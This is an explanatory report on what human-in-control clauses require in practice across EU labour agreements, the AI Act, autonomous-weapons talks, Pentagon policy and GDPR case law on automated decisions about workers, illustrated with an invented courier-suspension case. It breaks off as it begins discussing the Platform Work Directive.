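# What human-in-control clauses require in practice in labor, weapons and product law

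## What a human-in-control clause is and how it can fail

A human-in-control clause is a provision in a law, agreement or policy that requires a person to direct, supervise or be able to correct an automated system. Such clauses appear in a European labour agreement, the European Union's AI Act, the rules for medical devices, the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons and the Pentagon's orders on weapon development. Their drafters all worry that a machine will make a serious mistake about somebody and no one will be able to catch it, but they differ considerably on what the human should do.

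In an invented case, a parcel company uses software to review its couriers' records every night and propose shift changes, lost bonuses, warnings and the occasional account suspension. By morning, 400 decisions are waiting for a regional manager, each with a name, a score and an "Approve" button. None takes effect until the manager clicks the button. The manager has other work and spends an hour on the list, or nine seconds per decision. One decision concerns a courier whom the software logged as absent for three days. The courier was in hospital and had phoned the dispatcher, but the dispatcher's notes are in a different program, which the manager has no reason to open. The manager approves the decision, and the courier's account closes at noon.

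A clause saying "a human must be in control" might not have required the company to do anything differently, because the wording fits two readings. The company's lawyer would point out that a person approved every decision and could have refused any of them. The courier's lawyer would answer that control means more than clicking a button, and that the manager needed the dispatcher's notes and much longer than nine seconds.

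Real clauses can be nearly as bare. In the framework agreement on digitalisation of the European Social Partners (2020), the federations that represent employers and unions across the EU, the central sentence is that human control over machines and AI "should be guaranteed in the workplace". Diplomatic support for human control can also leave open what it requires. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia and Austria both supported human control over autonomous weapons, but Russia wanted to leave the forms and methods of control to each state, while Austria warned against "a myriad of national approaches", according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

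### The overseer and the loop

Legal texts have many names for the person whose job is to supervise a system or review its outputs, including "operator", "reviewer", "commander" and "natural person". The plain word for all of them is "overseer".

An overseer is "in the loop" if the system does nothing until that person approves, and "on the loop" if the system acts by itself while the person watches and can stop it. The terms are most common in military debate. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* matches "in the loop" roughly to what the Pentagon calls semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets or target groups that an operator has selected. "On the loop" comes closest to operator-supervised weapons. Under the Pentagon's definition, reproduced in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of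 autonomous weapon systems* (2023), these weapons can choose and engage targets without further input once active, but an operator can override them.

Whether a system has a human in the loop or on the loop depends partly on how people choose to use it. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision on each target, which puts a human in the loop.

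Being in the loop, where a person must approve what the machine does, is often stricter than watching it with the power to stop it, but not always. The parcel manager is in the loop, and someone who must approve 400 things in a morning may have far less control than someone who watches a single machine with a working stop switch. Approval can also cover only one step. The Pentagon counts some "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous because an operator picks the target, although nobody approves anything after launch.

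Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. Researchers had documented it in aviation and other fields long before there was any AI law. EU lawmakers later wrote the term into Article 14 of the AI Act, which uses it to mean "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output (European Commission, *Article 14*). *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal consequences of naming the bias there. Measuring how strongly it affects trained people requires experiments.

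Rubber-stamping means approving a system's outputs without a real chance to find and change wrong ones, or without really trying to. Automation bias can lead to it, but so can overwork. The manager may have a low opinion of the software and still click because nine seconds is too little time to check its output. A reviewer with a whole afternoon for each case can make an honest attempt and still drift towards the system's answer. A warning about over-reliance might help that reviewer, but not the manager, who needs fewer cases or more hours.

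A human-in-control clause can make matters worse if its existence reassures people. One commentator complained in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about the AI once somebody is overseeing it.

### Control before, during and after use

People can exercise control before a system runs, while it runs, or after it produces a result. A clause may concern any of these stages, and many disputes about control are over which stage counts.

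Control before use means setting limits. At the parcel company, somebody decided that the software may propose suspensions and that three days of absence are enough to trigger one. That person had more influence over what happened to the courier than the manager did. For weapons, the limits might concern the kind of target, the area and the length of the mission. Human Rights Watch (2026), commenting on a draft in the Geneva talks, urged states to keep a measure under which only a human can change a system's target and mission parameters.

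Such limits can be tight or very loose. During the last session of the Geneva talks, the chair recorded an understanding of what it means for people to pick a "specific group of targets". According to the United Nations transcript, the phrase covers a particular formation that the personnel planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, but not a category of objects within which the system works out for itself what to hit. A human sets something in advance in both cases, but chooses the targets only in the first.

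Most people think of human control as control during use, which means approving what a system does, watching it and stopping it. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that overseers can halt them "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar. The halt must be safe because some machines do more harm when they stop abruptly than when they carry on. In the weapons talks at Geneva, Türkiye put on record that it does not read the text as requiring "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use.

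Review and correction come after the decision. Where employers use AI in recruitment, evaluation, promotion or dismissal, the 2020 agreement provides that an affected worker can ask for human intervention or contest the decision. This works only if the worker finds out about the decision, someone has kept the records, and the harm can be undone. The courier might get the account back, and perhaps the lost pay. An inquiry into a mistaken strike cannot undo the deaths, though it can assign responsibility and change the rules for the next mission.

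Control at one moment can partly make up for its absence at another. If the parcel company barred the software from proposing suspensions, the manager could click through shift changes in nine seconds each without much going wrong. A quick and generous appeals desk would also help. Problems arise when each party assumes that the real control happens elsewhere. The designers and the manager rely on each other, and both rely on the courier to complain.

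### What kind of text, and whom it binds

What a clause is worth to the courier depends as well on the sort of document it stands in.

The 2020 agreement is a commitment between the employer federations BusinessEurope, SMEunited and CEEP and the union federation ETUC. It covers all workers and employers, public and private, according to EU-OSHA's *Framework agreement on digitalisation* (2024), but does not itself bind them. The signatories committed their member organisations to promote and implement measures "where necessary" within three years, and to report on progress. If nothing had happened in a country after four years, the federations would work with their counterparts there to find the best way forward. The parcel company did not sign the agreement, so the courier has little to rely on in court unless a national law or a collective agreement adopts the principle.

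The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it binds companies and public bodies directly in every member state, without needing national laws to implement it. It divides duties between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market under its own name, and the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. In the invented case, the software maker is the provider and the parcel company is the deployer.

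In December 2026, the EU AI Act's oversight clause is in force, but no regulator can yet enforce it against the parcel company. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that "in force" may only mean that a transition period has begun, while "applicable" means that a regulator can enforce the regulation. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the duties for many high-risk systems, including those in employment, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products that already have their own safety legislation, the date is 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

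The EU's 2024 directive on platform work covers people who get their jobs through apps. Like other EU directives, it is addressed to governments. Each member state must achieve the required result but chooses the form and methods, so a courier would normally rely on the national statute, which may be stricter in one country than in another.

Medical device law generally requires a manufacturer to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration in the United States, or an independent certifying body in Europe, before it sells any but the lower-risk devices. The required evidence depends on the device's intended purpose, which is the use the manufacturer declares for it. If that use is to assist a radiologist who also reads the scan, the manufacturer must show that the device and the radiologist are safe together. But the approval mainly binds the manufacturer, and the hospital decides how many scans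 the radiologist reads in an hour.

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that 128 countries have ratified. They concern lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which identify, select and engage targets without an operator intervening in those tasks. On 4 September 2026, a group of governmental experts adopted by consensus a "set of elements" for a possible future instrument. Türkiye had announced that it would join the consensus only on the understanding that the elements create no new legal obligations and that each "must" in them restates an existing duty under international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. In November, the treaty's members agreed to two more years of talks without committing to binding rules (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). A state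 that ignored the elements would break international law only if it also violated IHL or another existing obligation.

The US military's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, is an internal Pentagon order, not a directive in the EU sense. It binds the people who design, authorise and operate weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. In 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update it. According to the Pentagon's summary, the 2023 version requires designers to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" by the people who command and operate a weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the drafters had replaced "shall", the usual word for a legal duty, with "will". An official attributed the change to the Pentagon's style guide.

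Congress could turn parts of the directive into statute. In June, a Senate committee approved a defence bill with provisions on human judgment (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The bill does not define what that judgment would involve, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

### Five questions for any clause

A clause's legal force determines who might get into trouble, but the manager can learn very little from it about what to do with the list. Five questions address that more directly, and the parcel company's six-word clause leaves all of them unanswered.

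1. Who is the overseer? It could be the manager, the executive who chose the three-day threshold, or someone at the software maker. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the AI Act's list of deployers' duties, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. With weapons, the commander who plans an attack and the operator who watches the screen may be different people, hours apart.

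2. What must they know? Overseers need to understand the system, including where it tends to go wrong, and they need the facts of the case in front of them. Training can supply the former. No course on the software would have told the manager that the courier was in hospital.

3. How much time do they have? An employer can halve the time per decision by doubling the list, without touching the clause or the overseer's job title. In combat the enemy may set the pace, and Just Security counts the time available to engage among the factors that determine how much human judgment is appropriate.

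4. What can they change or stop? In the AI Act's terms an overseer should be able to "disregard, override or reverse" an output. A button for that is easy to build. Whether it works depends on what happens next: if the manager refuses a suspension, it may lapse, or it may come back on tomorrow's list. And a manager whose own bonus depends on clearing the list by ten o'clock has the power to refuse and a reason not to use it.

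5. Who checks that they do it? Candidates include a works council, a regulator, a court or a superior officer, and any of them will need records. Deployers under the AI Act must keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, so far as they control them. But a log of 400 approvals looks the same whether every decision was right or nobody read them, so the checker also needs some measured test of whether the overseer notices errors.

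## The 2020 European agreement between employers and unions on digitalisation

The 2020 agreement leaves all five of these questions to managers and workers' representatives in each country, sector and company, and sets out a procedure for answering them.

### Who signed and what they promised

Four organisations, known in EU jargon as "social partners", negotiated the text between June 2019 and March 2020 and signed it in June 2020. ETUC represents 45 million trade union members in 41 countries, according to the European Social Partners' *About the project*. BusinessEurope represents companies of every size through their national federations, SMEunited represents crafts and smaller firms, and CEEP, since renamed SGI Europe, represents public employers and providers of public services.

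Article 155 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union gives employers' organisations and unions two ways to put an agreement into effect. They can jointly ask the European Commission to propose it to the Council, where national ministers can turn it into EU law. Or they can carry it out themselves, through their own members and by whatever means are usual in each country. The 2020 agreement is of the second kind, called "autonomous". *The European Framework Agreement on Digitalisation*, by the labour lawyer Senatori (2020), calls the first route "hardly conceivable" for this agreement because the text consists mostly of procedure and has few rules that a law could impose.

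ETUC's commentary, the *European Social Partners Framework Agreement on Digitalisation Interpretation Guide* (2022), calls implementation "binding for all member organisations". This duty applies to the national federations but does not bind the parcel company, which is at most a member of one of them. The signatories also accept questions about the text's meaning only from their member organisations.

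The agreement covers platform work only where an employment relationship exists under national law, so it does not apply if the courier is self-employed.

### The wording on human control

In Section 3, "Artificial intelligence and guaranteeing the human in control principle", the European Social Partners wrote that human control "should be guaranteed", but no definition follows. They then listed "measures to be considered", the first of which is that the deployment of AI "should follow the human in control principle".

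The rest of the list is more useful. It recommends a risk assessment that covers "confirmation bias or cognitive fatigue" as well as physical and psychological safety. Confirmation bias, the habit of noticing whatever fits a view one already holds, can lead a reviewer to accept a machine's suggestion. Cognitive fatigue fairly describes the parcel manager's state by the three-hundredth decision. The drafters had some idea of how oversight fails, but they did not say who should carry out the assessment or what an employer must do if it finds problems.

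The signatories also wanted AI to be explicable, to a degree that depends on the context and the seriousness of the consequences, so the company would owe the courier a fuller explanation for closing an account than for moving a shift. Finally, "checks will need to be made to prevent erroneous AI output". This is the most demanding item in the list, but it doesn't specify who does the checking.

ETUC's guide adds little to the agreement's sentence on control. Its comment that the section "intends to secure control of humans over machines" only repeats that sentence. The guide goes beyond the agreement in one place, its comment on fairness, which includes "the right to have a human make a decision". That right is not in the agreement the employers signed.

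Under the passage that comes closest, a worker can contest an AI-based personnel decision or ask for human intervention, and employers should inform workers about such uses of AI. A challenge can come "along with testing of the AI outcomes", which could matter a great deal to the courier, since a test might reveal that the software treats every hospital stay as an unexplained absence. But the agreement lists this passage, too, under "measures to be considered".

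Senatori also found that the signatories did not say whether a worker who contests a decision and turns out to be right can have it reversed. Later in 2020 a committee of the European Parliament was clearer, saying that employers should tell workers how to request a human review "in order to have an automated decision reversed". For an enforceable claim, the courier would need a different legal basis, such as Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions made solely by automated means.

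### The five-stage process

The signatories put most of their effort into a procedure that management and workers' representatives are supposed to go through together.

1. They explore the technology and build enough trust to discuss it openly.
2. They map its benefits and risks for job content, working conditions, relations at work and the way the company organises its work.
3. They agree on a strategy with goals.
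4. They adopt measures, which can include a pilot, a timetable, a budget and a division of responsibilities.
5. They monitor the results together and decide whether to go round again.

At every stage the workers' representatives are to receive the facilities and information they need to take part effectively.

This process could have helped the courier more than any appeal. At the second stage, a representative who knew the depot might have mentioned that sick couriers phone the dispatcher, and that the dispatcher's notes are in another program. At the fourth stage, the two sides might have agreed to connect the programs, or to have someone phone the courier before any suspension. At the fifth, they could have counted how many suspensions were mistakes.

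Senatori considers the procedure the agreement's most promising part for a similar reason. He notes that companies usually involve workers only once a tool is in place, after the decisions about its design and adoption have been made. Mangan is more doubtful in *Agreement to Discuss* (2021), a commentary in the Industrial Law Journal. He could not tell what the third stage is meant to produce, and he saw a risk that the agreement would lead to little beyond frequent references in policy documents.

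The agreement also has no rule for resolving a deadlock. If the couriers' representative wants the two programs connected and management refuses, the agreement offers only more discussion. That may reflect how it was negotiated. According to ETUC, the employers' main priority was the process, while the unions cared more about the list of issues, and the text is a compromise that includes both.

### What the members did with it

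The members had until 22 June 2023 to implement the agreement, and the signatories published a table of national initiatives each year. The first table, *Implementation of the ETUC/BusinessEurope/SMEunited/SGI Europe Framework agreement on Digitalisation* (2021), opens with an Austrian law on working from home. Employers and unions negotiated the law with the government, and it requires a written agreement between employer and employee. The law goes well beyond translating the framework agreement, but it does not concern control over AI.

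In the table for the third year, the Austrian entry follows the agreement's own headings. Under "human in control", it lists events about AI at work and a research project on digital assistance systems, which produced a handbook and advice on involving workers (ETUC, BusinessEurope, SMEunited and SGI Europe, 2023). None of these obliges an employer to give anyone power over an AI system. Belgium reported agreements on the right to disconnect in 29 sectors and subsectors and another 340 in individual companies. On AI, it reported that its National Labour Council would "soon begin reflections". Bulgaria's entry begins with an agreed translation and its publication on the partners' websites. The entries for Germany and the Netherlands take up about six pages each, while those for Slovakia, Slovenia, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom all start on the same page.

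These tables are weak evidence of what the agreement caused, because members could list measures that were already under way. Austria's entry, for example, includes a €150 million digitisation fund that the country's Chamber of Labour had started in 2018, two years before the agreement was signed.

Translation can be an adequate form of implementation when an agreement contains rules, as the same European organisations' 2002 agreement on telework did. Senatori notes that Italy implemented it by translating the text with minor changes. The agreement defined telework, as Mangan points out, and required the same workload and performance standards for teleworkers as for comparable staff on the employer's premises, so an Italian employer could read the translation and know what to do. A faithful translation of the 2020 sentence on human control gives the parcel company no such guidance.

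A full report on implementation was due in 2024. The European Social Partners posted a notice on their joint website that it would appear "upon adoption". Their support for national members also came late. The first of the four regional seminars that ETUC lists for the joint project took place in Dublin in October 2023, more than three months after the implementation deadline.

Since June 2025 any signatory has been able to ask for a review of the agreement, but none seems to have done so publicly. Work on the subject continues in TransFormWork 2 (2026), the successor to an EU-funded project that promoted the agreement in seven member states. The new project covers AI and algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor or evaluate work. In June 2026, employers, unions and officials met in Brussels for a seminar titled "Human in control". In closing remarks, Cinzia Del Rio of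 the European Economic and Social Committee called for a common European framework to replace "the fragmented approaches we see today" (European Training Foundation's *Human in control* (2026)).

### Later agreements with firmer wording

In October 2022, unions and government employers signed a more definite agreement on digitalisation for central government staff. They described its contents as "common minimum requirements" that provide for individual and collective rights (TUNED and EUPAE's *SDC CGA Framework agreement digitalisation* (2022)), whereas the 2020 signatories had offered measures to consider.

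The AI article in the agreement between members of the European Social Dialogue Committee for Central Government Administrations requires a "human-in-command" approach so that decision-making "remains transparent, explainable, comprehensible and reversible". The requirement of reversibility settles the point that Senatori had found open. The members also agreed on checks to "prevent or correct" erroneous output, so the employer must still act when a mistake gets through. An administration must always be able to reject a type of AI and must have access to the source code of its algorithms. Source code will not explain every result, since a machine-learning system's behaviour depends largely on what it learned in training. But an administration that can read the code and is free to drop the product is in a much stronger position than one that has to rely on the supplier's assurances.

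Another article requires a "reasonable and fair workload", arranged in consultation with the employees concerned. The negotiators put it under health and safety and were probably not thinking of people who review AI outputs. Still, it is one of the few provisions in these agreements that an official with 400 decisions to approve by noon could cite. The agreement does not say which official should review a decision or how long the review should take.

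Its legal force is less certain than its wording suggests. The signatories chose the route under Article 155 that requires a Council decision, and the Council can decide only if the Commission makes a proposal. Governments then have two years from the decision to comply. At the signing, Klaus Heeger, secretary-general of the union confederation CESI, nonetheless called the agreement "a direct source of rights for workers", as quoted in CESI's *EU social dialogue*.

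The Commission had already declined, in March 2018, to put forward the same sector's 2015 agreement on informing and consulting staff, as EPSU (2018), the federation of public service unions, announced. EPSU sued and lost. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a duty to pass on every agreement would give employers and unions a power of initiative that they do not have.

National and company agreements avoid this problem because the parties can usually bind themselves. *Collective bargaining on artificial intelligence at work* (2025), a survey by Eurofound, the EU agency for working conditions, describes several. The strongest is Hilfr2, which the Danish cleaning platform Hilfr signed with the union 3F in 2024. The cleaners are employees, and Hilfr takes full responsibility for its algorithms' decisions. Hilfr must explain and justify these decisions, and workers can contest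 them through Denmark's system for resolving labour disputes. Under such an agreement, the parcel company could not have blamed the software maker, and the courier could have taken the case to somebody outside the company. However, most of the safeguards Eurofound describes apply after a decision has taken effect and do not require anyone to look at it beforehand.

Under a national cross-industry agreement in Spain, companies must give workers' representatives clear information about the AI used in hiring, evaluation, promotion and termination. Agreements in banking and insurance have since added clauses, mainly to protect workers from indiscriminate use of algorithms and to make AI-driven decisions about their working conditions transparent. Deutsche Telekom and its works council signed a manifesto under which AI must not harm employees' safety, health or fundamental rights. The manifesto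 limits the effects AI may have on employees but does not specify who ensures that the company respects this limit.

Such agreements are still unusual. Eurofound cites a 2024 study in which 20% of the service-sector unions surveyed across 32 countries had an agreement that dealt with AI, and 42% were in some kind of talks about AI. In Spain, 110 of 1,773 collective agreements in 2023 regulated new technology of any sort. Eurofound sees the 2020 agreement as an inspiration for national developments. This is plausible, but the clearest influence Eurofound reports is that of joint European declarations in banking and insurance on talks in those sectors.

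### What works councils add

A works council is a body that employees elect to represent them inside a company. Where one exists, the talks that the 2020 agreement recommends can become a legal duty.

The weakest form of that duty is consultation, because an employer that has consulted properly can still go ahead. Under a 2002 EU directive, employers above a certain size must inform and consult employees' representatives about decisions likely to bring substantial changes in the organisation of work. Senatori argues that digitalisation "certainly" counts. Belgium has had a more specific rule since 1983, and it has come up in recent negotiations in the country's banks and insurers. An employer planning to invest in technology with major effects on staff must explain in writing what the technology is, why the company wants it and what its social impact will be, and must then consult on matters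 such as jobs, health and training. The AI Act will separately require employers to tell workers about high-risk systems before using them.

Representatives also need to understand what they are being consulted about. A 2021 amendment to Germany's Works Constitution Act presumes that a works council needs an outside expert whenever it has to assess AI, and the employer pays for the expert. At the parcel company, an expert could ask how often the software wrongly reports an absence, which the couriers are unlikely to know.

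German works councils have something close to a veto as well. An employer needs their agreement before it introduces technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, and software that logs couriers' absences would normally qualify. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides. The council therefore cannot block a system forever, but management cannot simply wait for the talks to fail, as it can under the 2020 agreement. The council can use this leverage to negotiate conditions, which might be that the software never proposes suspensions or that no manager has to review more than 40 cases in a morning. At IBM in Germany, an agreement with the group's works council sets conditions for introducing, operating and expanding IT systems, including AI, according to Eurofound.

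Senatori thinks this kind of involvement suits digital technology better than collective bargaining alone. Bargaining typically fixes rules in advance, but a company keeps making new decisions about its software. Workplace representatives, where they exist, can respond to each decision.

### Soft wording or useful flexibility

The agreement's own terms support the employers' case for a loose text. It covers companies of every size in all sectors, and tells members to avoid "unnecessary burdens" on small firms. A garage with six mechanics cannot demand source code from its suppliers, as a central government can, and would not know how to use it. The signatories also believed in 2020 that most European companies were still in the early stages of using AI, so detailed rules might have fitted the wrong products. Senatori found the loose wording a possible "source of disappointment" but accepts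 that solutions have to vary with the company, the sector and the job.

This justifies flexibility about methods, but less clearly about whether a wrong decision gets reversed. A garage owner who dismisses a mechanic on a program's advice can reconsider as easily as a bank can, and probably faster.

Unions have another reason for suspicion, because a non-binding agreement can delay legislation. In January 2021, SMEunited asked the European Parliament to reject a proposed right to disconnect, out of respect for the social partners and their new agreement. According to Mangan, the Parliament still called for the law, but said that any legislative proposal should wait until the three years for implementing the agreement had passed. ETUC disputed that an agreement could have this effect. The social partners later tried to negotiate a binding text on telework, but ETUC says that after more than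 a year, two of the three employer organisations refused to propose any wording.

In *Artificial Intelligence for Workers, Not Just for Profit* (2025), a resolution of its executive committee, ETUC still cites the European agreements on digitalisation, including the 2020 one, as good examples of what social partners can do when there is political will. But the resolution also calls for an EU directive on algorithmic systems at work that would reinforce "the human-in-control principle" and give workers and their representatives the right to "challenge and overturn" AI decisions. ETUC's model is the chapter on algorithmic management in the Platform Work Directive. That directive already binds governments, but it covers only gig workers, as union representatives complained to Euronews (2025).

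## Court rulings and EU rules on automated decisions about workers

The courier's best legal argument comes from Article 22 of the GDPR, which is outside labour law. A company can avoid the article by having a person take part in the decision, so courts and regulators have had to decide how much that person must do.

### The Uber and Ola drivers in Amsterdam

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three linked cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. One case concerned four Uber drivers, three in Britain and one in Portugal, according to the press account in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands*. Uber had told each of them that it was permanently closing their account for fraud. Only one of the four messages explained what the driver had supposedly done.

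Uber denied that software had made these decisions alone. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm commentary, a program called ERAF checked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of Uber's operational risk team then made the final decision. Internal protocols required them to consider facts besides the program's output. Both had to agree before Uber deactivated anyone, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the earlier ruling in the case.

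On paper, this arrangement is much better than the parcel company's, and the court of first instance accepted it in 2021. EU Law Analysis (2021), a legal blog, attributes that ruling partly to Dutch civil procedure, which lets a court accept one party's statement if the other side does not contest it.

The appeal judges wanted evidence, but Uber did not explain how its employees had influenced the decisions. The judges also saw no sign that anyone had contacted three of the drivers or let them give their side. Uber said its risk team in Kraków investigated every case by hand, but the company gave no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a blocked driver before deciding whether to close the account permanently, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. The court concluded that Uber had not shown the reviews to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the translation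 that the London barristers' chambers Fountain Court (2023) quote. The decisions about these three drivers therefore counted as solely automated.

The remaining driver lost on this point because Uber had held a personal interview before the deactivation, which the court thought made real human intervention plausible enough. An interview is good evidence that a person took part, but weaker evidence that the person was willing to change the outcome. An interview would have helped the courier in the invented case, who could have mentioned the hospital.

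The company lost because it did not prove that the Kraków employees had properly reviewed the files. The judges did not establish that the employees never opened a file, and a company with conscientious reviewers but no records might also have lost.

The other two cases were mainly about information. The drivers wanted to know how Uber matched them with passengers and set fares, and how Ola calculated a "fraud probability score" for each driver. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, people can request meaningful information about the logic behind automated decisions. The court granted most of the requests. Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary in a Dutch privacy law journal, that the companies had to disclose which factors they used and roughly how much weight each carried, in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons. Uber and Ola had objected that this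 would expose trade secrets, and Uber also argued that it would help fraudsters avoid detection. The court found that withholding everything was neither necessary nor proportionate.

A lower court later found that Uber had not complied with the order to give two of the deactivated drivers the information. It awarded them €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply with*, published by their union, ADCU.

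Metikoš considers the outcome only a partial victory, because the court limited this right to information to solely automated decisions. If an algorithm does most of the work and a person makes the final decision, the driver may get no explanation. This gives companies a reason to add a person at the end of the process, even one who does very little. The Austrian data protection authority had taken a broader view in 2020, when it granted a similar request although the decision was not fully automated.

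### What "solely" means in Article 22

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Losing an account and the income that comes with it qualifies as such an effect. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on the contract or on consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

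Article 22 therefore does not apply if a person takes a real part in the decision. If nobody does and an exception allows the automated decision, a person must be available to intervene afterwards. The 2020 agreement's right to request human intervention is similar to this later intervention but lacks its legal force.

If any click counted as human involvement, the article would protect almost nobody. The EU's data protection authorities addressed this in guidelines finalised in February 2018. As Metikoš summarises them, human intervention must be more than symbolic and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. BDK Advokati adds that this person should consider all the relevant data. The parcel manager has the authority to refuse a suspension and is probably competent to judge one, but never sees the dispatcher's notes.

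In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case in which one company ran the software and another employed the person using its output. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated a score for how likely a woman was to repay a loan, and a bank refused to lend to her. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time.

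The judges were trying to close a gap. The agency could explain the score but would have had no duty to if it had not "decided" anything, and the bank often could not explain it.

Under this reasoning, if the parcel company's manager approves all 400 proposals every morning, a court might treat the software's proposal as the real decision and the manager's click as a formality. But the court in SCHUFA gave no figure for how often a person must depart from a score before reliance on it stops being "strong".

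### How regulators judge the reviewer

In its advice on Article 22, the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024) accepted that public bodies may use software to select people for closer examination without a specific law permitting it, provided that somebody then assesses each case with "meaningful human intervention". The body must also examine and counter the risk of discrimination beforehand, and check again periodically. By the same logic, Uber could keep using software to flag drivers as long as a person really decided what happened to them.

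In March 2025 the Dutch data protection authority opened a consultation on what makes human intervention meaningful. Its draft required reviewers to have real power to overrule the algorithm and to use it when a case called for it, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. The second requirement is more demanding, because a company can show with a screenshot that its reviewers have an "Override" button but has to examine cases to show that they press it when they should.

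According to the authority's summary, *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), respondents to the consultation asked for practical examples and clearer definitions, including of what a "decision" is and when it affects someone significantly. Several also asked about the document's legal status. The final version appeared in July 2025 as a set of practical tools, announced in Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025). It is guidance, so a company that ignores it can be penalized only if it also breaches the GDPR. But the authority does use it, and refers the Dutch tax administration to it in *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken*, a letter about automated risk selection.

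The right to ask for a human does not help people who do not know they have it. PPC Land reports that nearly two in five Dutch residents were unaware of the right in survey research the authority published in April 2026.

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten its rules on automated decisions. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone assessing whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. The solicitor Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions.

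British law thus wrote the regulator's word "meaningful" into statute, but made the consequences of falling short much less serious for companies. In the EU, a significant decision without meaningful human involvement is unlawful unless an exception applies. In Britain, it is generally lawful if the organisation tells the person about it and lets them respond, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. Data protection law would therefore allow a British parcel company to remove the manager from the process and let the software suspend couriers, provided that a courier can get a person to review the decision. A careful review after a complaint might even help the courier more than a nine-second check beforehand, although the account would already be closed by then.

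The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published its draft interpretation of the new rules, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, on 31 March 2026. Chambers' note for employers, *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean for AI*, reduces the test to two conditions: a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect, and must have the authority to change the outcome. Someone who only hears appeals does not meet the first condition.

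Many employers seem to fall short of this. The regulator spoke to more than 30 of them about recruitment software and found that they often relied on the tools alone, without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making*. The sample was small and not random, but the ICO's later draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

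### The fine against Uber

In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the second-largest GDPR penalty so far, according to Sterling's Reuters report *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The case began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers in France. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software had temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud, for example because they seemed to take detours to raise the fare. It had also deactivated drivers with low customer ratings, some of them permanently. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), published by the French authority CNIL, the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions.

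Uber has appealed. It says the suspensions were usually brief and it never automated permanent deactivations. The authority accepts that the conduct has stopped.

For a company that employs reviewers, the Amsterdam ruling is still a better guide than the fine. If nobody took part in the decisions behind the fine, the authority had no reviewers' work to assess, and almost any reading of "solely" would have covered the case. PPC Land therefore seems to overstate the fine's significance when it describes it as the start of enforcement of the Dutch guidance on meaningful intervention.

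### What the Platform Work Directive adds

Directive (EU) 2024/2831, the Platform Work Directive, is much more specific about the human overseer than Article 22. Its rules on algorithms protect everyone who works through a digital labour platform, including the self-employed, so couriers do not first have to prove they are employees. Platforms must tell these workers which automated systems monitor them or make decisions about them. The main rules on human control are in Articles 10 and 11.

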